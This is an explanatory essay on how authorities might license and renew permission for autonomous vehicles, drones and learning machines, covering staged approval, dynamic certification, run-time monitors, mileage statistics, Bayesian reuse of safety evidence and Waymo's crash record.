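The argument is sound for sensors but too strict for software that developers train on driving data. A network trained on thousands of examples of pedestrians hesitating at the kerb in daylight may also predict their movements better after dark, if the sensors can detect them. But the network improves only when the developer retrains it, so a car could drive for a year on the same software and be no better at driving in snow. The next stage of a licence should therefore depend on how a particular version performs.

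Granting permission in stages also limits the harm from undiscovered faults, even in a system that doesn't learn. If a new system starts with a small fleet on easy roads, any faults will hurt fewer people before they are found. This is part of the reason for David Danks and Alex John London's plan to approve driverless cars the way medicines are approved, and for the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year.

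A retrained system could also retake its test far more easily than a person can. The Michigan team's simulated trips took about 936 hours, or 39 days, on rented computers. That is too slow for a company that releases a version every month, but the trips are independent, so ten times as many computers could finish them in about four days. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, describes safety as "a marriage, not a wedding" (Stanford CIS, 2026), meaning that it has to be maintained for as long as the vehicle is on the road and can't rest on a single test.

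A car that learned in the field would be much more like a teenage driver. Its own experience would change how it drove, so a period of supervised driving on easy roads could prepare it for harder ones. Two cars of the same model might deserve different stages of licence after a year in different towns. But a neural network might forget how to stop at a crossing while it learns to drive on motorways, which teenagers rarely do. So an examiner would have to retest the old skills along with the new ones, and be able to move a car back a stage.

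## What would a renewable licence for a learning machine involve?

To license a machine that learns in use, an authority would have to test it repeatedly and decide what to do when it failed. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) give the fullest plan for this in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the American government, produced it for the US Air Force's research laboratory, with military systems in mind.

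Under their plan, an authority would license a system for particular missions in particular environments, operated in a set way. The licence would often cover people and a machine working together. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, adds that an authority might license only certain combinations of people and machines, because only those have proved dependable together.

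### Claims, evidence and arguments

The authority would base its decision on "dependability cases". Like safety cases, they combine claims, evidence and arguments, but they can also cover security, reliability and how well the system does its job.

A developer's claim that a drone won't fly into obstacles depends on a narrower claim, that the drone can detect buildings and other structures in flight. The evidence might include test results, mathematical proofs about the software, how the developer built the drone, and the drone's record in similar conditions. The developer also has to explain why this evidence is enough. Five hundred flights without a collision would be weak support if none of them went near a power line.

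Tate and colleagues describe a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it is more likely to hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority could first license it for light winds over flat ground. It could then grant separate licences for stronger winds and for ground with obstacles, but not yet for both together, before finally granting a general licence.

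The separate licences are sensible because errors that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A drone can safely drift three metres off course over an empty field, or pass two metres from a tree in still air, but if it did both at once it could hit the tree.

The armed forces could start using the drone as soon as a restricted licence allowed it to do useful work. Its flights would then provide evidence for widening the licence.

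### An answer key for behaviour

To judge a system's behaviour, testers need a standard that doesn't come from the system itself. Tate and colleagues call this a "normative oracle". It combines an answer key, a way of grading behaviour against the key, and a score. An oracle may specify the best action, or it may only judge the result. For example, testers can tell that a robot stuck in a ditch chose a bad path, even though choosing a good path across rough ground is difficult.

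Some oracles would be simple automatic checks, such as whether a voltage is within its limits. Others would rely on expert opinion, for instance about how well a robot works with its operator. Because developers derive the oracles from users' needs rather than the system's design, the standard can stay the same while the system learns.

An oracle can also give a warning before the system fails. Suppose a delivery robot must stop at least one metre from pedestrians. A robot that usually stopped two metres away in January and 1.2 metres away in June would pass both times, but its examiners should ask why the gap is shrinking.

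Tate also wants testers to find out why a system acts as it does. A robot that drives into a tree may have failed to detect it, failed to recognise it as a tree, lacked the information that trees are impassable, or planned its path badly. It may also have hit the tree to avoid something worse. A system that consistently acts for the right reasons is more likely to cope with situations that nobody tested. But testers can tell these explanations apart only if they can inspect the steps between sensing and acting, which is difficult when a single AI model does everything.

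### After the machine enters service

Tate and colleagues think that testing may never end for a system that keeps learning. The authority would re-license it at intervals, after particular events, or both. Testers would repeat old tests to check that the system could still do what it did before. The system might then receive a wider licence or one for different missions. If it had become worse, its operator might be able to reset it to the state in which it entered service. This is an advantage over licensing people, although a reset would erase anything useful the machine had learned, such as how to avoid a new power line.

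Some of the oracles could run inside the machine as run-time monitors, which check its behaviour while it works. If a unit's decisions began to differ more from the standard, the monitor could trigger a recall of that unit. Other checks would have to be done in the laboratory, because they need human judgement or more computing power than the machine can carry.

Building a check into a machine adds software that itself needs checking. Tate and colleagues cite a bug in the Boeing 787's transponder system, which broadcasts data about the aircraft. Developers built a test for misaligned data packets into the routine for dealing with them. But they set no performance standard for that routine and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

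In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues discuss monitors that switch a system to a safer alternative when something goes wrong. For a delivery robot, the alternative might be a simple program that stops it. Someone would still have to verify the monitor and the switch by other means, and the monitor shouldn't learn from the same experience as the system it monitors. If both gradually learned to accept smaller gaps around pedestrians, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

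The plan was incomplete, as its authors made clear. They judged that the testing methods available in 2016 weren't good enough for putting learning systems into service. For example, developers lacked good ways to turn requirements written in ordinary language into standards that a computer could check.

### Approval in stages, as for medicines

In 2017, David Danks and Alex John London proposed approving driverless cars in stages, like medicines. They argued that ordinary performance standards work only when the regulator knows the conditions in which a device will operate. A driver decides whether a road is suitable for cruise control, but a self-driving car has to judge this for itself. Regulators can't easily use a pass mark like those for brakes to measure how well it does so.

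*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) proposes that the regulator approve the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. Its example is a delivery truck that travels between an airport and a few depots. If the same truck started delivering to any address in a city, it would need a new assessment, even if its software hadn't changed.

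In the middle stage of testing, developers would deliberately put the vehicle in a range of increasingly difficult situations on real roads. London and Danks consider it relatively uninformative to claim that a vehicle has driven two million miles without an accident, because the claim leaves out where it drove. Driving on dry motorways, for example, would reveal little about how the vehicle handles icy side streets.

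The proposed regulator could block sales until a developer met its safety benchmarks, demand all the data from design and testing, monitor the vehicles after approval, and order changes. It would also have to protect the developer's trade secrets.

Pedestrians can't opt out of a trial on their street the way patients can refuse to join a drug trial. London and Danks accept that this concern is legitimate, but reply that some faults will appear only on public roads, so it is better to have a regulator that can adjust or stop the experiment. This is a good argument against releasing vehicles without supervision, but it doesn't settle how much risk a regulator may impose on people who never agreed to it.

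The comparison with medicines is also limited for systems that keep learning. A drug may affect new patients in unexpected ways, but a tablet made ten years after approval should have the same ingredients as the one in the trial. Staged approval therefore suits a fixed version of a system entering new places better than one that keeps changing. London and Danks would reassess a vehicle whenever any part of what the regulator approved changes, so a car that learned every day would need a new assessment every day.

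### Revising where a machine may work

Danks later helped to develop the idea into "dynamic certification". *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a certificate should list permitted pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Developers and regulators would revise the list as they learned more. The stages resemble London and Danks's, but a system can also move backwards through them.

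In their main example, a drone delivers parcels in an area where a robot is also making deliveries on the ground. The drone needs a wireless connection and must land where it is if the signal fails. On each move in their simplified model, it loses the connection with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>. Once on the ground, it reconnects with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. The danger is that it lands on the robot. A computer program finds the flight plan that maximises the following probability:

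*P*(the drone reaches its goal without first landing on the robot)

At first, the designers know little about the signal, so they assume that *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are equal. Under this assumption, the best plan succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designers recalculate using the model. They might then allow flights only where *p*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.15. This might permit flights in a suburb but not in a city centre, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could then fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers.

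A limit of 0.15 still allows frequent forced landings. If signal losses are independent, a drone at that limit has only about a 20% chance of making ten moves without one (0.85<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.20). Its safety therefore depends on most forced landings missing the robot. The model treats the robot's movements as random, so the result could be wrong if real robots often wait where drones tend to come down.

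Changing the context can sometimes make the uncertainty irrelevant. If the drone can land on rooftops, where there are no delivery robots, it can complete its task safely whatever the two probabilities are. But the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move away, and the designers would then need to add the drone's battery to the model.

The final stage of testing also checks for systems that work as designed but do something their users don't want. For example, a drone might deliver every parcel on time by flying low over people's gardens, and its designers might not realise this was a problem until residents complained.

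### What human licences take for granted

Licensing a machine requires deciding what to test. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting with the licence that people need for the same job. The authority would adapt each part of the human test and then look for abilities that the test assumes candidates already have.

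A written exam works reasonably well for pilots because their memory is limited, so they have to understand the subject to answer the questions. Software could store the rules without being able to apply them, so Fisher and colleagues would instead test it in situations where it has to use them. Examiners could also skip assessing temper, which a machine doesn't have, and wouldn't need to test landing for an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude.

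What examiners assume about people is harder to list. A pilot will notice if a wing comes off, and may sense from an unfamiliar vibration that something is wrong. Pilots also know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. No examiner asks about these things, but developers would have to build them into an autonomous aircraft.

The authority must also decide when the machine may break a rule. For example, a drone that is about to crash should enter a forbidden zone over empty land rather than come down in a crowded area. The licence has to require useful work as well as safety, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground.

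This method should help an authority find gaps in its tests, but the list of things that are obvious to people has no clear end. The authority will discover some omissions only after an accident, which is another reason to make the licence renewable.

### A helicopter without a pilot's judgement

The US Navy already approves aircraft and pilots separately. Engineers clear an aircraft on technical evidence, assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer qualifies the pilot, partly on flying hours and knowledge of procedures, but ultimately on trust in the pilot's decisions when something unexpected happens. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, Costello (2020) examined whether a machine could earn both approvals.

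Costello, himself a naval officer, used flight data from a helicopter fitted with a system that could choose a landing site and land there. A safety pilot was on board throughout. In controlled tests, the system made 33 landings and met its contract requirements. The testers also drove a golf cart into the landing area to check that the system would abandon its approach.

It then made 46 landings during an exercise with US Marines in the Californian desert. It landed successfully even when dust blocked the safety pilot's view. But when Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, as they normally would for a pilot, the system classed the bags as obstacles and chose another place. It also rejected sites because of small shrubs and tumbleweed that a pilot would have ignored. The safety pilot had to take over several times.

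Costello showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter pilots. They all agreed that the system wasn't ready to make decisions reserved for a pilot. Its developers had built it as a demonstration, with large safety margins, so the officers' verdict doesn't show what newer systems can do. The system often failed by refusing to do something safe, and a test that counted only accidents would have missed those failures.

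A commanding officer's trust is a hard standard for a developer to meet, because two officers may disagree about the same landing. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) discusses the rating scales that test pilots use, which turn a series of yes-or-no judgements into a score. Scales like these could make examiners more consistent, although the scores would still depend on the examiners' opinions.

Costello and Adams (2023) continued this work in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, which reports on a two-day meeting in June 2021 where officials, companies and academics agreed on an approach to certifying autonomous functions in naval aircraft. Their example was an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to find the end of a refuelling hose in flight. Costello and Adams also note that a military authority, unlike a civil one, may accept the risk of software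 that hasn't met every development requirement. A licensing scheme that works for the navy might therefore be too permissive for civilian use.

### Who decides, and what does the licence cover?

| Scheme | Who assesses? | What triggers reassessment? | Does it cover a design or a unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based licensure (Tate and colleagues) | A certifying authority | A set interval, an upgrade, learning or a warning from a monitor | A design at first, but the authority can recall and re-license a unit |
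| Staged approval (London and Danks) | A new regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration | Any change to the hardware, software or conditions of use | A design together with its conditions of use |
| Dynamic certification (Bakirtzis and colleagues) | Regulators, working with developers | New evidence about the system or its surroundings | Mainly a design, for listed uses and contexts |
| Clearance for pilots' tasks (Costello) | Navy engineers, with advice from officers who qualify pilots | New software, equipment or aircraft | A design, for a particular task |

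Fisher and colleagues' method could supply the test requirements for any of these schemes. Only Tate and colleagues clearly plan for units that change separately once in service. The other schemes could also apply to single units, but someone would have to work out how to examine hundreds of machines that had each learned different things.

Parts of these ideas have reached official American guidance. In 2019, a later testing framework from IDA became the basis of a course for the staff who buy equipment for the US armed forces. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous testing, run-time assurance and data analysis to support "task-based certifications". But the guidebook is advice for testers, and it is unclear whether any authority has yet given a renewable licence to a machine that learns in use.

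### Cost and delay

Licensing each unit could be very expensive. Suppose a company has 200 robots that learn separately, and each needs a four-hour test every three months. Testing them all would take 3,200 hours a year, compared with 16 hours for a single shared design. Simulation could reduce the cost, because the company could test copies of all 200 programs at once. Examiners would still have to check some of the physical robots, since worn or crooked sensors wouldn't show up in a test of the software alone.

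Design changes also take more work under a licensing scheme. Tate and colleagues point out that engineers have to make the change and then rebuild the case for the licence. A change to one requirement may undermine several arguments that relied on it.

London and Danks accept that their scheme would probably slow development, but think the gain in safety would be worth it. This is less obvious when the delayed change is itself a safety improvement. Suppose a fault injures one person a month and reviewing the fix takes three months. The delay would lead to about three injuries. If the fix had a 10% chance of containing a new fault that would injure 20 people before anyone corrected it, releasing it without review would cause two injuries on average, so it would be better not to wait. If the chance were 20%, the average would be four, and the review would be worthwhile, provided it caught the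 fault.

A licence with detailed conditions also lets the authority limit when the vehicles can drive. If the original fault appeared only in fog, for example, the authority could stop them from driving in fog until it had reviewed the fix. This would protect people in the meantime but make the service less useful.

### Would regulators be able to do it?

Regulators would have at least as much work under these schemes as under the UN rules, and would have to repeat it at every renewal. In their later paper, from 2024, Bakirtzis and colleagues say that an authority must be able to restrict or revoke permission as well as widen it. They also warn that without better ways to model and measure these systems, dynamic certification could become a checklist. Officials might then renew licences because the paperwork was complete.

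London and Danks expect a specialist regulator to become more skilled as it sees data from many companies. It could eventually design its own simulations and road tests and share them with developers. But they recognise the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that depends on developers to explain their systems would be especially vulnerable.

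They expect the politics to be difficult as well. Such a regulator would benefit each member of the public only slightly, while a few developers would bear most of the cost and so have more reason to lobby against it. Starting with a small number of high-risk systems may be more realistic than creating an agency to license every robot.

### A result that goes out of date

A learning machine may change as soon as a test ends. If the authority tests it once a year, the latest result will be six months old on average. Monthly tests would reduce this to about two weeks. But machines don't always learn at a steady rate. A robot that moves to a new warehouse may change more in a day than it did in the previous year, so the authority should also require a test after events like this.

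Run-time monitors can help between tests, but they can detect only the problems their designers specified. If a car gradually learns to pass closer to cyclists, a monitor will detect the change only if its designers included passing distance in the standard.

The surest way to keep the licence applicable to the version in use is to stop the machine from using what it learns until it has passed another test. Between renewals, it would be what Defense Acquisition Magazine calls "Learned AI" rather than "Learning AI". The machine could not correct its mistakes quickly, but that seems acceptable for a car on a public road.

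## How much safety evidence survives a change?

An authority deciding whether to renew a licence would want to know how safely the system had driven so far. But road deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. After each software update, the authority would have to decide whether the miles driven before it still count as evidence of the system's safety.

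### How far must a fleet drive?

Suppose a system causes *r* deaths per mile on average, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*rn*</sup>

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, testers need a distance that a system with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death. For any confidence level *C*, they set e<sup>−*rn*</sup> equal to 1 − *C* and solve for the distance:

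*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r*, a fleet must drive without a death for about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to American roads. The death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

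These distances are minimums. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

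The formula ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who later revisited the problem defended the formula as a check on exaggerated claims. A company's claim is too strong if its mileage would not support it even on the generous assumption that nothing has changed.

### A fleet that keeps changing

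A hypothetical company has 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 150 million miles. The table compares this fleet with one private car that drives 12,000 miles a year, assuming that no failures occur and the software stays the same.

| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Miles needed | The fleet | One private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 22 months | 23,000 years |
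| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 9 to 10 days | 320 years |
| One event per million miles | 3 million | About a week | 250 years |
| One event per 1,000 miles | 3,000 | About 10 minutes | 3 months |

If the company updates its software every six weeks and the mileage count restarts with each update, each version drives only about 17 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, they rule out only rates above about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 16 times the American average. The software may be far safer, but the driving record alone couldn't show it.

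Resetting the count matters much less for common events. The fleet needs about a week to test for an event that happens once per million miles, which leaves five weeks before the next update.

A car that learned separately from the rest of its fleet would be much harder to assess. Showing from its own record that it was unlikely to kill someone would take 23,000 years, so examiners would have to rely on tests and on frequent events such as hard braking. Even showing that an event happens less than once per 1,000 miles would take three months, and by then the car might have learned to drive differently.

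### Does the count have to go back to zero?

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that recommended statistical methods treat any change to a system or its surroundings as invalidating earlier evidence. Applied literally, these methods would discard the evidence from 100 million miles of safe driving because the music player got a new icon. But counting all the old miles after a major update could be dangerous, because those miles provide no evidence about faults that the update introduced.

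Developers can justify keeping some of the old evidence by rerunning old tests on the new version, which engineers call regression testing. For example, they might replay 10,000 recorded encounters with cyclists.

Replaying a recording becomes less reliable once the new version acts differently from the old one. If the old version braked for a cyclist and the new one wouldn't have, the recording doesn't show what would have happened without braking. Nor does the car's safe stop prove that it needed to stop. Developers have to simulate the missing outcome, perhaps including how the cyclist would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that such reconstructions depend on the simulation model and may not be definitive.

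In shadow running, the new version receives live data from the sensors while the old version drives the car. Engineers then study the moments when the two versions disagree. If this happened once every 10,000 miles, the hypothetical fleet would produce nearly 300 disagreements a week, including some in situations nobody had thought to test. But the new version's decisions never affect what the car does. If it would have changed lane, for example, the test can't show how it would have handled the traffic there.

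Both methods depend on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad describe logging each decision with the software version and the driving conditions. They studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. This software can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the records count both kinds of failure together, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

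The case for keeping old evidence is stronger if the developer limits what an update can change. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that can bring the car to a stop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning might keep the accident rate roughly constant while the main driving model changes. However, a retrained model may fail in new ways that the safety system can't correct. For example, a system that brakes for obstacles ahead could compensate for a model that overlooks a parked lorry, but not for one that drifts into the next lane.

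### How certain is "no worse than before"?

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and their colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to calculate how much old evidence an authority can keep. In Bayesian inference, assessors begin with a probability that the system is safe enough and revise it as evidence arrives. Normally, they must assign a probability to every possible accident rate, which may require a lot of guessing. With the conservative method, they state only beliefs they can defend, then use the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

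In the main example by Zhao and colleagues, assessors are 90% confident before road testing that a car's death rate is 100 times lower than the human rate. They want to be 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car's death rate is just above the human rate, because a long clean record is more likely at that rate than at any higher one.

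The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1. A clean record hardly changes the probability of the good case, but it multiplies that of the bad case by e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The required distance is:

*n* = ln(19/9) / *r* ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the standard calculation, but it depends on the assessors having good reasons for their initial confidence. If they start out only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles.

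Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company replaces it with version B. The distance B must drive depends on how sure the assessors are that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death | Time for the hypothetical fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | Between six and seven weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | Nearly 14 months |

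With updates every six weeks, resolving even a 1% doubt would take slightly longer than the version would stay in use. With a 20% doubt, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's clean record, because the assessors had strong independent reasons to think A was safe, while for B they have only a rather weak comparison with A.

The calculation fails if B is worse than A and the assessors were wrong to be so confident. Engineers might justify 99% confidence for a small correction to ordinary code, whose effects they can trace, but it is much harder to see how they could do so for a retrained neural network. A company's history of updates would add confidence only slowly. By the same formula, the company would need about 300 harmless updates in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 makes the car more dangerous. At one update every six weeks, that would take nearly 35 years.

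More of the old evidence carries over if the changed system, B, is likely to be no worse than the original, A, however safe A turns out to be. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent failures, B will fail only in situations where A would have failed. That assumption could be wrong, for example if the monitor makes a car brake for no reason on a motorway.

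If assessors are 90% sure that the change from A to B did no harm, the method can't justify more than 90% confidence in B before B has driven any miles, even if A drove a billion miles without a death. A company with an excellent safety record therefore still needs a good argument that each update did no harm.

Regulators already accept arguments of this general kind. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) notes that terms such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent" occur in the certification and licensing of critical systems. The Bayesian calculations add a way to check how much confidence such a claim deserves.

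The same problem arises when the surroundings change but the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of the situations it meets in winter and 9% in summer, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous.

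In the paper's example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only about 120 in summer. An authority that counted the winter record in full would overvalue it about eightfold, though discarding it would waste some evidence. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and an assessor would probably find it harder to compare two neural networks than two seasons.

### Releasing a version gradually

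A company can also put a new version in a few cars first. If 100 of the 3,000 robotaxis ran it for a week, they would drive about 96,000 miles. A week without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one per 32,000 miles, but it would provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates how far ahead a clean record can justify confidence. If assessors are initially 90% sure that a fleet has no design faults that could cause an accident, then after two months without such an accident they can be about 94% confident that the next ten months will also be free of them. A growing fleet will cover the same distance sooner, so this confidence will apply to a shorter period.

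The method suits an autonomous crane in a factory better than a car, because a simple machine in a controlled place is more likely to be free of dangerous faults. It also assumes that the machine doesn't change. A ten-month forecast is of little use for software that the company will replace in six weeks, unless the company can show that the replacement is at least as safe. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without steadily falling.

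### Counting warning signs

Crash figures are slow to reveal a bad update, so the European Commission has been studying safety performance indicators. It presented this work to the UN's experts in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, "lagging" indicators record harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, while "leading" indicators record warning signs, such as near misses and risky driving.

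The research tested how well different measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. Time-to-collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, scored 0.832.

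These scores are values of a statistic called the area under the curve, on which guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.883 means the measurement ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

That is a good result, but an indicator with this score can still predict individual crashes poorly. It might flag 80% of crashes along with 20% of normal stretches of driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, analysts would get about 25,000 false alarms for every crash they caught.

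Such indicators are more promising for comparing whole fleets. If robotaxis start following other cars more closely after an update, the change should be visible within days, well before it shows up in the crash figures. The authority could then ask for an explanation, in addition to receiving the manufacturer's regular incident reports.

However, the SHRP2 data come from human drivers. An automated system may react faster and follow safely at a shorter distance, or it may crash for reasons unrelated to the car in front. A developer could also train its cars to leave large gaps, which would raise their scores without improving how they drive around pedestrians. The Commission's researchers plan to analyse more datasets and collect data on the road, which should show whether the indicators work for automated driving.

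### What does Waymo's record show?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
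|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average human driver in those places. The company publishes the data behind the comparison, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The results don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

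Waymo's total is very close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't meet the test for deaths. That test requires one unchanged system and no deaths, whereas Waymo's total combines miles from many versions, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths.

Waymo doesn't separate its published crash rates by software version either. It says that smaller groups would have less statistical power, and that newer versions already account for a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling versions is reasonable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but the good record of earlier versions could hide a poor recent one.

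The fleet is now large enough for Waymo to publish results for individual versions. According to Waymo (2026), it had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a version used by the whole fleet for six weeks would drive about 23 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes, whereas Waymo would have about 15 at its average rate. A difference that large would be clear for a single version.

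It would be much harder to tell whether one version was worse than the last, because a 25% rise in injury crashes would add only about four crashes in six weeks. So Waymo has to look for such problems mainly before release, by testing each new version against the company's own acceptance criteria.

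## Should permission attach to the vehicle, the software or the company?

Waymo's published safety record combines many software versions, thousands of cars and the decisions of one company. If the record got worse, an authority could take the cars that crashed off the road, withdraw one software version from the whole fleet or suspend the company. Its options would depend on whether it had given permission to the vehicles, the software or the company.

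### Aviation's separate certificates

An airliner needs several permissions before it can carry passengers. The aviation authority gives the manufacturer a type certificate for the design and issues a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. In Europe, each airliner also needs a one-year certificate showing that someone has reviewed its condition and records. The organisation that manages the aircraft's maintenance can usually extend this certificate twice before another full review is due. The pilots hold personal licences, with an extra rating for the model they fly, and must keep passing checks. The airline holds an air operator certificate, which depends on its management, training and maintenance.

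Aviation authorities can ground one aircraft for a damaged wing, one pilot for a failed medical, or every aircraft of one model, and leave other permissions in place. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, authorities around the world grounded every Boeing 737 MAX. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Airlines kept flying their other models, and the pilots kept their licences. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new pilot training.

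The individual certificates gave no protection here, because each aircraft matched the approved design and the design was at fault. Extra layers of approval help only if one of them covers what went wrong. In a driverless car, the software does the job a pilot does in an aircraft, so an authority can't rely on a separate licence like a pilot's to cover the software's judgement.

### When is it worth examining each vehicle?

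A car's risk of crashing has a part that it shares with every copy and a part of its own:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = *s* + *u<sub>i</sub>*

Here *s* is the part that comes from the design and software version, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is the part that comes from car *i*'s wear and repairs and, if it learns locally, its own experience. An authority can learn about *s* by testing any copy, but it can learn about *u<sub>i</sub>* only by examining car *i*. If the cars are identical, licensing a thousand of them separately repeats the same exam result a thousand times.

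Suppose repairs have left a crooked camera on 1% of a fleet of 1,000 cars. An inspector who checks ten cars at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). To find all the crooked cameras, someone has to check every car, though each check can be short.

Road traffic law already identifies individual cars through registration. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (McLachlan, 2022) traces British number plates to the Motor Car Act 1903. People had asked for a way to identify individual vehicles so that drivers who had left the scene could still face justice. A robotaxi has no driver, but investigators can use its plate to find the company, whose records should show which software the car was running.

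Periodic inspection checks the car's condition. Under the EU's minimum rules, a private car is first inspected after four years and then every two years, while taxis are inspected every year. A robotaxi that drives 80,000 kilometres a year would travel as far between inspections as many private cars do in five years. A yearly check may be too infrequent for sensors that a minor knock can move.

In April 2025, the European Commission proposed revising these rules so that inspectors would test more electronic safety systems. They would also check that software affecting safety or emissions is the authorised software and that nobody has tampered with it. This would help to find cars that missed an update. If an update reached 98% of a fleet of 100,000 cars, 2,000 would still be running the old version.

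An integrity check compares the software with a reference copy, so it can't show how the car drives. It would be of little use for a car that learned locally, because there would be no correct copy for comparison. An inspector could instead feed the car's computer a standard set of recorded scenes and compare its decisions with those of the approved version. This wouldn't be a full driving test, but it might show that one car had begun to leave cyclists less room than the others.

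### Approving the software separately

Some developers of driving software don't build cars, and several carmakers may want the same system. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a vehicle with regard to its ADS, so the authority could end up reassessing much the same software for each vehicle type. In October 2026, the United Kingdom and its approval authority, VCA, presented the UN's experts with a paper on approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, which is a part approved independently of any particular vehicle.

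According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper cites lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems as examples of parts for which UN rules already divide responsibility between suppliers and vehicle manufacturers. Separate approval would allow independent audits of the supplier and avoid repeated assessments. But the paper warns that the requirements may be hard to split, that information may be withheld, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible.

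Splitting the requirements is the most serious difficulty, because driving decisions depend on the vehicle. Suppose a developer tunes its software on a car that can brake at 8 m/s², which needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes are on. A loaded van that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres. Braking 15 metres from a pedestrian would therefore be safe in the car but could be fatal in the van.

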